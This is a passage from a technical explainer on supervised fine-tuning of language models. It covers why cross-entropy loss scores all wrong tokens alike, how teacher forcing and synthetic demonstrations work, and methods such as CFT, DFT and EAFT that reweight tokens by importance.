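# The limits of training language models to imitate human answers

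## Learning from human-written answers, and three complaints about it

A language model is a program that predicts text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step in turning it into an assistant. People write good answers to a collection of requests, and further training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. Researchers in robotics and control call the same method behaviour cloning, where the recorded behaviour might be a driver's steering. Nearly every competitive assistant has been trained with some version of SFT, but researchers have complained about it since at least 2020. First, the quantity that training minimises does not reflect how harmful an error is. Second, many requests have no single correct answer to copy. Third, the people who write the answers often write worse ones than the model could give.

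### From predicting text to answering questions

A model reads and writes tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, by repeated practice at predicting the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then a product with one factor per token:

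p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given its prefix, which is the prompt plus the part of the answer that comes before the token.

None of this makes the program answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pretraining, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, says in two sentences that Bush was president and served two terms, gives the dates, and stops.

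SFT accounts for only part of the difference. Lambert divides the training that follows pretraining into three stages. SFT comes first and mostly teaches the model format and the basics of following instructions. The second stage adjusts the model to people's preferences between answers, and the third trains it on problems whose solutions a program can check.

### One demonstration, from the contractor to the weights

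InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented example of a model trained on human-written answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test. Most prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model in a web interface. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered personal details out of the training set. Contractors had to write the earliest prompts themselves, because few people sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. For each prompt, a contractor (the demonstrator) worked out what the user probably wanted and wrote the answer the model should give (a demonstration), or skipped the prompt if the user's intention was too unclear. This stage used about 13,000 training prompts. The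 demonstrator was guessing what the user meant, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guess could be wrong.

Yang shows a demonstration of this kind in *Post-training*, a 2026 lecture for Stanford's language-processing course CS224N. The request is to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The human answer begins "A giant rocket ship blasted off from Earth carrying astronauts to the moon", and the astronauts later come home with moon rocks to show everyone.

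Training software cuts the answer into tokens and looks up what probability the model gives to each one. Here are the first four, with invented probabilities and one token per word for simplicity:

| Prefix (after the prompt) | Reference token | Model's probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | A | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| A | giant | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| A giant | rocket | 0.40 | 0.92 |
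| A giant rocket | ship | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The last column is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A probability of 1 would cost nothing. The cross-entropy loss is the average over the answer's T tokens:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss for these four tokens comes to about 1.85. The software then computes which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in those directions. Afterwards "giant" might have a probability of 0.03 in that position, and a loss of 3.51. *Instruction Following, Learning from Preferences* (2026), a set of lecture slides from Ohio State University, makes explicit that training counts the loss only on the answer's tokens and uses the prompt only as context.

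Suppose the model's most probable second word was "big". During training, the next prediction would still start from "A giant", as the left-hand column of the table shows, because that is what the contractor wrote. This is called teacher forcing. It is efficient because the software can score every position of a demonstration at once, without waiting for the model to write anything, but it also means that during SFT the model never practises continuing from its own words.

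Real training repeats the procedure over batches of demonstrations and usually goes through the whole collection more than once. Ouyang and colleagues went through theirs 16 times. The model began to overfit after a single pass, as measured by its loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes still improved both the ratings that people gave its answers and the scores from a model trained to predict such ratings.

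### Sampling, and learning from a score

After training, there is no demonstrator, and the software builds an answer by sampling. The model produces probabilities for the first token, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. With τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As τ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches one.

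Sampling also makes a different kind of training possible. Let the model write its own answer, and then attach a number to it, the reward. Yang uses a news story about an earthquake in San Francisco. A summary that reports the quake, minor property damage and no injuries earns 8.0. Another, which says that the Bay Area has good weather but is prone to earthquakes and wildfires, earns 1.2. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the weights so as to raise the expected reward,

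E[R(x, y)], with y sampled from the model's own p(y | x),

so answers with high rewards become more probable and answers with low ones less so. Asking a person to score every sample would cost too much, and people's absolute scores are erratic. Developers therefore usually collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. In mathematics and programming an automatic check can often do the job. Lambert draws the contrast with SFT in terms of what gets judged: SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one given response, whereas training on preferences compares whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

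### Where the complaints come from

The three complaints come from a project on summarising Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with their own one-line summary, headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and these summaries make ready-to-use demonstrations. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long and fine-tuned models on them. They argue in the introduction that making human-written text probable is a different aim from producing good text, and they give three causes for the gap. First, maximum likelihood, which is the same objective as minimising the cross-entropy loss, does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a poorly chosen synonym. Second, it rewards the model for putting probability on all the demonstrations, including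 bad ones. Third, quality can drop during sampling because the model is working from prefixes unlike those it met in training (distribution shift).

The third cause concerns how people use the model as much as how they train it, and the obvious remedy is to sample more cautiously. Stiennon and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model in their final evaluations because this worked better than the alternatives they tried. They note that beam search, which extends several partial texts at once to look for a highly probable complete text, often helps but can produce repetition.

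OpenAI, where the work was done, said more bluntly in its public account that it wants models "to give high-quality answers" rather than imitate humans. A model trained to predict what a person would say might make something up when it is unsure.

The project did less to establish these causes than their later influence suggests. They appear as motivation, and the experiments compare SFT with RL on a learned reward. RL won, and labellers even preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own, but comparing two whole methods doesn't show how much each cause contributed. OpenAI also concedes that, because of the cost, the team never tried ordinary SFT on high-quality demonstrations collected with a similar budget. SFT's weaker results could therefore be due to imitation itself or to the quality of the Reddit summaries.

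Courses teach a different list of complaints. Sharma gives what has become the standard version in *RL for LLMs*, a 2025 lecture for Stanford's reinforcement-learning course CS224R that builds on the slides of CS224N. First, open-ended creative tasks, such as writing a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no right answer. Second, language modelling penalises all token-level mistakes equally, though some are worse than others. If the reference answer calls *Avatar* a fantasy TV show, replacing "fantasy" with "adventure" is a small mistake, while replacing it with "musical" is a serious one. Third, humans write suboptimal answers.

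That last complaint is broader than the earlier version. Stiennon and colleagues worried about poor demonstrations in the dataset, which careful selection could in principle remove. Selection won't help if people in general write worse answers than a model could. The complaint about creative tasks is new, and it applies to a large share of prompts. Of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues categorised, 45.6% asked for open-ended generation and another 11.2% for brainstorming, compared with roughly 18% for classification and question answering combined. Distribution shift is no longer on the slide, although it has the longest history of any of these problems in robotics.

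The list of complaints varies somewhat even within Stanford. Yang's 2026 slide includes the complaints about creative tasks and unequal mistakes but omits the one about suboptimal answers. *Instruction Following, Learning from Preferences* has its own version, based on the question of how to write a loss function for an answer that is helpful, polite, funny and safe. That complaint is more about specifying a good answer than about copying human ones.

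### Who writes the demonstrations now

Both Stanford lecturers open their slide with a limitation they call obvious, the expense of collecting correct answers from people. Developers have largely dealt with this expense by having models write the answers.

The human-written collections were small or narrow. InstructGPT had 13,000 prompts, Llama 2 had 27,540 examples that Meta gathered with hired annotators, and Natural Instructions had 193,000 examples but only 61 tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the move from such sets towards synthetic ones. It cites experiments in which training on Unnatural Instructions, a somewhat noisy machine-generated set, gave results comparable to training on curated human data. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), mixing human and synthetic data was routine by January 2026,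 with people mostly supplying seed data and doing spot checks.

An exact inventory is possible only when a developer publishes all of its training data, as the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did for the family of models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The smaller of the two reasoning models, Olmo 3 Think 7B, learned from 2,268,468 demonstrations, each containing a worked chain of reasoning as well as an answer. The published counts imply that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote roughly three quarters of them. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote about an eighth. Some prompts came from people, including 83,054 from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Another 6,800 came from OpenAssistant, a dataset of prompts and answers written by human volunteers, but the Olmo team kept only the prompts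 and had DeepSeek R1 write new answers.

Olmo 3 Instruct, the companion model that answers without visible reasoning, learned from 2,152,112 demonstrations. The team replaced old answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Some older human material may remain in this mixture, for instance in the 89,981 examples from FLAN, which converted existing language-processing datasets into instructions. Olmo 3 is only one open project, and the leading companies don't publish their choices, so outsiders can't tell how much human writing still goes into the strongest models.

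When a machine writes the demonstrations, the complaint about unequal errors still applies, since the loss is the same whoever wrote the reference token. The lack of a single right answer becomes somewhat less of a problem, because a model can answer the same prompt many times. The largest block of Olmo's data, about 753,000 mathematics examples, repeats each prompt 16 times, which leaves perhaps 47,000 distinct problems. Developers can also be highly selective when answers are easy to generate. For one large set of programming tasks, the team generated up to 16 solutions per prompt and filtered them with automatic tests, so the remaining demonstrations are better than the teacher model's average work.

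The complaint about human weakness becomes a complaint about the teacher model, because the student learns its habits along with its skills. Ettinger and colleagues had to filter out answers that mentioned other developers, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Before training the 32B model, they also removed answers in which the assistant claimed to be a model other than Olmo. A teacher can also stop being useful. When the team took the fine-tuned Olmo 3 Think and continued SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, another strong Alibaba model, performance fell, which they read as a sign of "approaching saturation on learning from imitation". The same answers became useful again when the team paired each with a worse one and trained the model to prefer the better answer.

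## How the training loss scores a wrong word

To predict the next token, a model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the score of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In terms of these scores, the loss for a reference token r is

ℓ = −ln p_r = −z_r + ln Σᵤ exp(z_u)

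The derivative of the loss with respect to each score shows what training will do. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, write it as

∂ℓ/∂z_v = p_v − 1[v = r]

where the last term is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction to the derivative. The reference token's score goes up in proportion to the probability it still lacks, and every other token's score goes down in proportion to the probability it has. These are all the ingredients. Nothing in the formula depends on what the tokens mean or on what would happen if someone believed them.

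### Two models with the same loss

Suppose two models have reached the word "fantasy" in the example "Avatar is a fantasy TV show", with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Model A: probability | Model A: derivative | Model B: probability | Model B: derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fantasy (reference) | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| adventure | 0.39 | +0.39 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| musical | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.39 | +0.39 |
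| Loss in nats | 0.511 | | 0.511 | |

Both models will write a wrong word 40% of the time. Model A's wrong word will nearly always be "adventure", which few readers would mind, while model B's will usually be "musical", which would mislead readers about *Avatar*. If "adventure" does 1 unit of harm and "musical" does 10, the expected harm is 0.49 for model A and 3.91 for model B. The loss is the same for both because it depends only on the probability of the correct word, which is 0.60 in each case.

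The training loss can even rank a more harmful model above a less harmful one. A third model that assigns probability 0.55 to "fantasy", 0.449 to "adventure" and 0.001 to "musical" has a loss of 0.598, which is worse than model B's, but its expected harm is lower, at only 0.46.

Training also doesn't correct the worse error any faster. If training could adjust the scores directly, one step of size 1 would raise the probability of "fantasy" to 0.77 in both models, leaving 0.23 on "adventure" in model A and 0.23 on "musical" in model B.

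Cross-entropy sets a target probability of zero for every token except the reference, and in that sense *EMO* (2023), which proposes a different loss, is right to describe those tokens as "equally incorrect". The downward pushes in the table are still far from equal, because they follow the model's current probabilities. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) gives an exact sense in which wrong tokens are equal by rewriting the training step as if the model had sampled a token and received a reward. The reward is 1 divided by the token's probability for the reference token, here 1.67, and exactly 0 for every other token, so "adventure" and "musical" lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one.

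Numbers are a good way to test whether scoring all wrong words alike does harm, because the size of a numerical error is easy to measure. Under cross-entropy, confusing 3 with 4 is penalized as much as confusing 3 with 7, as Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*. They added a term to the loss that is smaller when the model puts its misplaced probability on numbers close to the correct one. This raised a small Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 54.99% to 57.77%. Ministral-3-3B improved from 82.36% to 97.56% at telling the time from pictures of clocks, and its average error fell from 37 minutes to 8.

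A control experiment makes these gains harder to interpret. Zuo and colleagues scrambled the values of the digits, so that a simplified version of the term treated arbitrary digits as neighbours. On the clock pictures, another model scored 46.39% with ordinary cross-entropy, 68.61% with the true distances and 67.98% with the scrambled ones. On GSM8K, the scrambled version gave about half the improvement. The true distances scored higher than the scrambled ones on all five test sets, but most of the gain on the clocks must have come from something else, perhaps the extra penalty for any wrong digit. Distance is also a poor measure of harm for some numbers, since a telephone number that is off by one is useless. Zuo and colleagues concede that their assumption may fail for codes and identifiers.

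### A synonym and a date

"Equally" can also refer to different positions in the same answer. Take the reference answer "The company started in 1987", and treat the year as a single token. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.5 each to "started" and "began", and later 0.5 each to "1987" and "1978". At both positions, the loss is 0.693 nats and the upward push on the reference token is 0.5. Yet "began" is an acceptable substitute, while a false founding date is the sort of invented fact that worried Stiennon and colleagues.

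The loss on a reference token is larger when the model gives that token a lower probability, so it is not literally true that language modelling penalises all token-level mistakes equally. The loss is 0.105 nats at a probability of 0.9 and 4.605 nats, about 44 times as much, at 0.01. The upward push on the reference token's logit is 0.10 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Ruan and colleagues take the derivative to show that training weights all tokens equally, but this is true only in the sense that each token's loss enters the sum once.

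A large loss sometimes reflects a harmful error. A model that gives the correct date a probability of 0.01 will almost certainly print a false one, and training pushes hard against that. But the loss can also be very large when the model's preferred word is correct. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of the German "Ich fange an", which can be translated as "I will begin" or "I will start". If the reference has "start" and the model is nearly certain of "begin", giving "start" a probability of only 0.01, the loss is more than six times as large as when the model gives the correct founding date a probability of 0.5. Label smoothing, a common adjustment that gives other tokens a small share of the target, reduces the penalty but still leaves one preferred word per example.

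Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a reference token with a low probability may carry something the model needs to learn, or it may be a slip or a matter of taste where the model already had a good alternative. SFT makes its strongest corrections in both cases. Several methods try to deal with this by changing the weight of individual tokens.

### Why an exact copy would escape the complaint

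The Avatar example is limited because it uses only one reference word. Training averages the loss over many demonstrations, and that average reflects which errors people avoid. Suppose that 70% of demonstrators would write "fantasy" in this position, 30% would write "adventure" and none would write "musical". Model A's expected loss is then 0.640 nats and model B's is 1.739, so model A now correctly scores better, without anyone having to specify that "musical" was the worse mistake.

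This holds generally. Write q for the demonstrators' probabilities and p for the model's. The expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

E_q[−ln p(y)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy, H(q) = −Σ q ln q, measures how much the demonstrators vary among themselves, and training can't change it. The KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p), measures how far the model is from the demonstrators. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example the entropy is 0.611, which leaves a divergence of 0.029 for model A and 1.128 for model B. (Exchanging p and q gives a different quantity, which matters for tasks with many right answers.)

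The loss is therefore lowest when the model exactly copies the demonstrators' distribution. Such a model would make only the demonstrators' errors, at the same rates. It wouldn't matter that the loss doesn't distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones, because the model would add no errors of its own. Ruan and colleagues call the update "mode-seeking" because it drives the reference token's probability towards one. That happens if every prefix has a single reference token and training runs long enough. But when demonstrators continue the same prefix with different words, the loss is lowest when the model gives each word a probability equal to how often they use it there.

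There is also a guarantee for models that come close to a perfect copy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, set out a result from earlier work by Foster and colleagues. Let R be any measure of an answer's quality between 0 and 1. Then

expected R of the model ≥ expected R of the demonstrators − D

where D is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. If training picks the best-fitting model from a finite set of M candidates, and the set contains the demonstrators' true distribution, then D² is at most 2 ln(M/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidates and δ = 0.01, 10,000 demonstrations limit the loss of quality to 0.061, and a million demonstrations limit it to 0.006. The length of the answers doesn't enter.

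R can measure harm, so training with a loss that ignores harm still provides a guarantee about it. The guarantee is less reassuring for rare disasters. If R is 0 for a dangerous answer and 1 for any other, a limit of 0.006 still permits six more dangerous answers per thousand than the demonstrators would give.

Operations research has a more general version of this argument. A shopkeeper deciding how many newspapers to order can estimate the distribution of demand by maximum likelihood, ignoring costs, and then choose the order with the lowest expected cost under that estimate. Alternatively, the shopkeeper can pick the demand model that would have led to the lowest costs on past data. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compare the two approaches in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. With enough data, the first approach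 gives better decisions if the family of demand models includes the true one, because maximum likelihood extracts the most information from the data. If the family doesn't include the true model, the second approach gives better decisions.

The analogy makes SFT look better than it is in one respect. The shopkeeper uses the costs when placing the order. Ordinary sampling from a fine-tuned model has no such step, so neither training nor sampling accounts for a wrong dose being worse than a wrong film genre.

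### When some errors have to stay

The complaint still applies whenever the model cannot copy human answers exactly, because some errors then remain after training, and which ones remain depends on the loss.

The most obvious reason is a shortage of data. Most human-written collections have one demonstration per prompt, so the data doesn't show that 30% of people would have written "adventure". The model has to infer this from similar passages and from pretraining. That should be enough for a well-known series, so real training is unlikely to produce model B. But there may be few similar passages about the correct dose of a rarely prescribed drug, and a single demonstration with the right figure doesn't show which wrong figures would be dangerous.

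A model also has limited capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the limit at about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter under ideal training, with other estimates as high as 3.6. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 1.75 gigabytes of facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model often uses this capacity first for regularities such as grammar, and that arbitrary facts have to fit into what remains.

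How much a piece of knowledge reduces the average loss depends on how many nats it saves per use and how often it is needed. Suppose that learning a common turn of phrase saves 0.05 nats on one token in ten, and that learning the maximum dose of a drug saves 5 nats on one token in ten million. Learning the phrase reduces the average loss by 0.005 nats per token, and learning the dose reduces it by 0.0000005. If the model has room for only one, and both take up equal space, minimising the loss means keeping the phrase, which reduces the loss 10,000 times as much.

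Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of competition in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented biographies, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with web text for pretraining. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture or less, but learned about 80% of the facts in them when they made up 40%. Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack with whatever is worth most per unit of space. When the share of biographies is below the threshold, using the next unit of capacity for web text reduces the loss more than using it for biographies.

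Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still got almost all of the facts wrong. Larger models do better. Results from another experiment implied that doubling a model's size would cut the frequency needed to learn a fact by a little more than half. The Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families showed a similar pattern on questions about real people and things, with frequency estimated from Wikipedia page views.

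These are pretraining experiments with small models, and fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand answers may never exhaust its capacity in this way. But they do show that how often a fact appears in the training data affects whether a model learns it. Gu and colleagues improved the learning of real Wikipedia biographies fourfold by discarding half of them, which doubled the frequency of the rest. Adding compact versions of the key facts increased the number learned 20-fold. A developer who knows which facts are dangerous to get wrong can therefore repeat them in the training data without changing the loss.

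Early stopping has a similar effect to limited model capacity. Developers often end training when the loss on some held-out text begins to rise, and the model keeps whatever errors it still has. In one of Gu and colleagues' runs, biographies made up 20% of the training mixture, and the rule was to stop once the loss on general text had risen by 0.05 nats. Training ended after 20 billion of the planned 32 billion tokens, which limited the rise in average loss on general text but left most of the biographies unlearned.

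Limited capacity also removes the guarantee that Rohatgi and colleagues describe, because the set of possible models no longer contains the demonstrators' distribution. Cross-entropy can then select a bad model even when a good one is available. In an extreme case, a model might copy the demonstrators almost perfectly but give zero probability to an unusual answer that they give once in a thousand times. As soon as that answer appears in the data, the loss is infinite, and any mediocre model that gives every answer some probability scores better.

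### One false figure in a long answer

Averaging over tokens makes the trade-off worse for facts that occupy little space. Consider an answer of 200 tokens about a medicine, in which one token is the dose and the other 199 are explanation. Two models have these probabilities for the reference tokens:

| | Each of 199 ordinary tokens | The dose | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.222 |
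| Fluent model | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.185 |

The fluent model has the lower loss, although it will state the wrong dose 99 times out of 100. Its error on the dose adds 4.605 nats to the total loss, which is only 0.023 per token when averaged over the 200-token answer. Its slightly better prediction of the other words lowers the average by 0.060 relative to the cautious model. The cautious model would have the lower loss only if the fluent model's probability for the correct dose fell below about 5 in a million. Summing the losses instead of averaging them would multiply both models' losses by 200 and leave the ranking unchanged.

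Training software often averages the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch. A 1,000-token explanation then has 500 times the weight of a two-token answer that gives only the dose, regardless of which one a patient is more likely to act on.

The derivative of the loss gives the correct dose an upward push of 0.99, compared with 0.15 for each ordinary token, so the dose receives the strongest single correction. If the model can improve the dose without making anything else worse, further training will probably fix it. Averaging the loss becomes a problem when a better dose has to be weighed against better predictions on other tokens, for instance when a developer compares two finished models and keeps the one with the lower loss.

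In worked solutions to mathematics problems, only a small share of the tokens may determine whether the answer is right. Ruan and colleagues tested this by replacing tokens in correct solutions with the model's next most probable choices and letting the model finish from there. They counted a token as critical if every replacement led to a wrong final answer, and often fewer than 12% of tokens were critical. Zuo and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied the weight of the loss term they had added for numbers. A moderate weight worked best on most tasks, but accuracy on GSM8K kept rising as they increased the weight further. They attributed this to the small proportion of numbers in GSM8K's long written solutions.

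## Whether weighting tokens by importance helps

If equal treatment of tokens is a real fault in the loss, a model should improve when training gives the important tokens more weight. The change to the formula is small:

L_w = −(1/T) · Σₜ wₜ · ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The weights wₜ are zero or positive, and ordinary SFT sets them all to 1. The software treats each weight as a constant when computing the gradient, so a weight of 0.5 halves that position's contribution to the gradient. A weight of 0 removes the position from training, although the token remains in the prefix for later predictions.

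The hard part is deciding which tokens are important. A few methods test what a token does or use its role in the text. Most infer importance from the model's own predictions, which takes much less compute.

### Replacing a token to see what breaks

Critical Token Fine-Tuning (CFT), from Ruan and colleagues, turns their replacement test into a set of weights. For each training question in GSM8K, the procedure is as follows:

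1. The model writes a solution, always choosing its most probable token. The solution is kept for training only if its final answer is right.
2. The replacement test runs at every position, with the model's second and third choices. A token gets a weight of 1 if both lead to a wrong answer, and otherwise 0.
3. The model trains on the weighted loss, divided by the number of critical tokens.

In one example, "calculate" can be replaced with "determine" without affecting the result, but replacing "consider" with "break" leads to a wrong answer. The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on eleven mathematics benchmarks. For the "uncertain tokens" column, Ruan and colleagues trained on an equal number of tokens, choosing those where the model's prediction was least certain.

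| Model | Before training | SFT | Uncertain tokens | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

CFT scored highest on all five models, though it beat SFT by only half a point on Llama. On Qwen2.5-7B, training only on uncertain tokens gained 2.6 points, compared with 6.4 for CFT, so some of CFT's gain there may come from training on fewer tokens. On three of the other models, training only on uncertain tokens did slightly worse than SFT, which suggests that the replacement test does identify important tokens.

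The paper's findings are less relevant to imitating people than they look, because the demonstrations are the model's own solutions. The model already ranked every reference token in them as most likely, so training corrects no mistakes. It only raises the probability of those tokens at the points where a different one would have led to an error.

In an experiment closer to ordinary imitation, Ruan and colleagues trained OLMo2-7B on solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated which tokens were critical by comparing the probabilities from a CFT-trained model with those from the same model before CFT. Training on the top 15% of tokens beat training on all of them by 4.8 points.

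### Giving each kind of token a share

In some texts the role of a token is obvious from the format. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) uses questions about housing law, where a typical training example contains a short answer, a long citation and some standard prose. Citations made up 81% of the total weight in the loss and answers only 5%.

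Their remedy is to average the loss within each kind of token first, and then average across the kinds:

L = (1/K) · Σ_c (1/n_c) · Σ_{t in c} ℓₜ

Here K is the number of kinds, n_c is the number of tokens of kind c and ℓₜ is the loss on one token. With three kinds, the answers' share rises from 5% to a third, so each answer token counts nearly seven times as much. A second version gives each unbroken run of one kind an equal share, regardless of its length.

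Heimann and Jacob taught two models 1,176 facts that one of them, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, had no confident belief about. They measured learning by AUC, here the chance that the model correctly orders two cases with different answers to the same kind of question, so guessing gives 0.5. Qwen scored 0.560 before training, 0.652 after SFT and 0.760 after training with balanced kinds. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.630 after SFT and 0.748 with balanced kinds. Most of the gain over SFT came from learning the facts in the training set better. On groups of questions left out of training, Qwen scored 0.603 with balanced kinds and 0.576 with SFT.

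Qwen learned the answers just as well when training ignored the boilerplate altogether, with an AUC of 0.768. But it then picked the right citation out of ten only 38% of the time, compared with 98% under balancing. Users may still need tokens that get little weight in the loss.

The gain also depended on knowing which kind each token belonged to. Automatic groupings that used no labels achieved at most a third of the gain, while labels from a language model achieved nearly all of it where the kinds had distinctive words. Someone has to decide, for example, that a legal answer deserves as much weight as its citation, and that decision adds information about importance that the ordinary loss lacks.

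### Reading importance off the model's predictions

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which needs no labels or replacement tests. They weight each reference token by p, the probability that the model currently gives it. As the last section mentioned, SFT acts like training with a reward of 1/p for the reference token, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a reward of 100. They attribute unstable training and overfitting to these large rewards. Multiplying by p gives every reference token a reward of 1.

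The effect on the reference token's score is drastic when the model finds the token unlikely and slight when it finds it likely:

| Probability of reference token | Upward push, SFT | Upward push, DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Wu and colleagues trained five models with SFT and with DFT on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of worked mathematics solutions, and averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks. The average was higher with DFT than with SFT for all five models. SFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 21.25% to 23.62%, and DFT raised it to 37.15%. SFT raised Llama 3.1 8B from 1.00% to 6.33%, and DFT raised it to 11.02%. They sampled answers at temperature 1, which probably favours DFT to some extent, because a model that puts more probability on its top tokens samples fewer bad ones.

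Tokens can also be weighted by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is at a position, regardless of which token the demonstrator wrote. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) computes the weight by taking the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens' probabilities and dividing it by ln 20, which is about 3.0. The weight is 1 if the 20 tokens are equally likely, 0.23 if two tokens have probability 0.5 each, and close to 0 if one token has nearly all the probability.

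The method, EAFT for short, targets what Diao and colleagues call confident conflicts, where the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token and the demonstration has another. They give the example of a model that predicts "ball" and has to learn "truncated icosahedron". SFT makes its largest corrections on these tokens, and they suspected that these corrections damage abilities unrelated to the training task. When they left out tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, most of this damage disappeared.

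EAFT doesn't teach mathematics any better than SFT, but it makes the model forget less. After training on 19,000 correct solutions written by a large Qwen3 model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 69.3% on mathematics with EAFT and 69.4% with SFT. Its average on three general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point with EAFT and by 4.6 with SFT. Two other models showed the same pattern.

### Easy tokens and hard tokens

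DFT gives more weight to tokens that already have a high probability under the model, whereas a long tradition of methods does the reverse. Focal loss, a standard method in image recognition, multiplies the loss by a power of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so that easy cases count for less. Wu and colleagues note that DFT does the opposite, and argue that memorising is a bigger problem for large language models than failing to fit their data. Rho-1 (2024), an early example of choosing tokens during pretraining, keeps those on which the model's loss most exceeds that of a reference model trained on curated text, so it tends to drop tokens that the model already predicts well.

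Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that easy tokens, such as common words and phrases, are so numerous in SFT that they account for most of the gradient before the model has learned the rare tokens on which correct reasoning depends. This is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own on the point.

Both sides can be right about the gradient. In the 200-token answer about a medicine, the fluent model's push on the dose was 0.99, against 0.15 on each ordinary token. But the 199 ordinary pushes add up to 29.85, so the dose accounts for only about 3% of the total. With DFT, its share would be 0.04%. (Adding up pushes is a rough guide, because those from different positions can reinforce or cancel one another in the model's shared weights.)

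Even the division of methods into two groups is unreliable. Shen and colleagues list ProFit among the methods that amplify sparse, informative tokens, but according to *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026), ProFit discards every token whose probability is below a threshold.

The best test of the dispute so far is by Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They use a family of losses with one adjustable number, α:

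f(p) = (1 − p^α)/α

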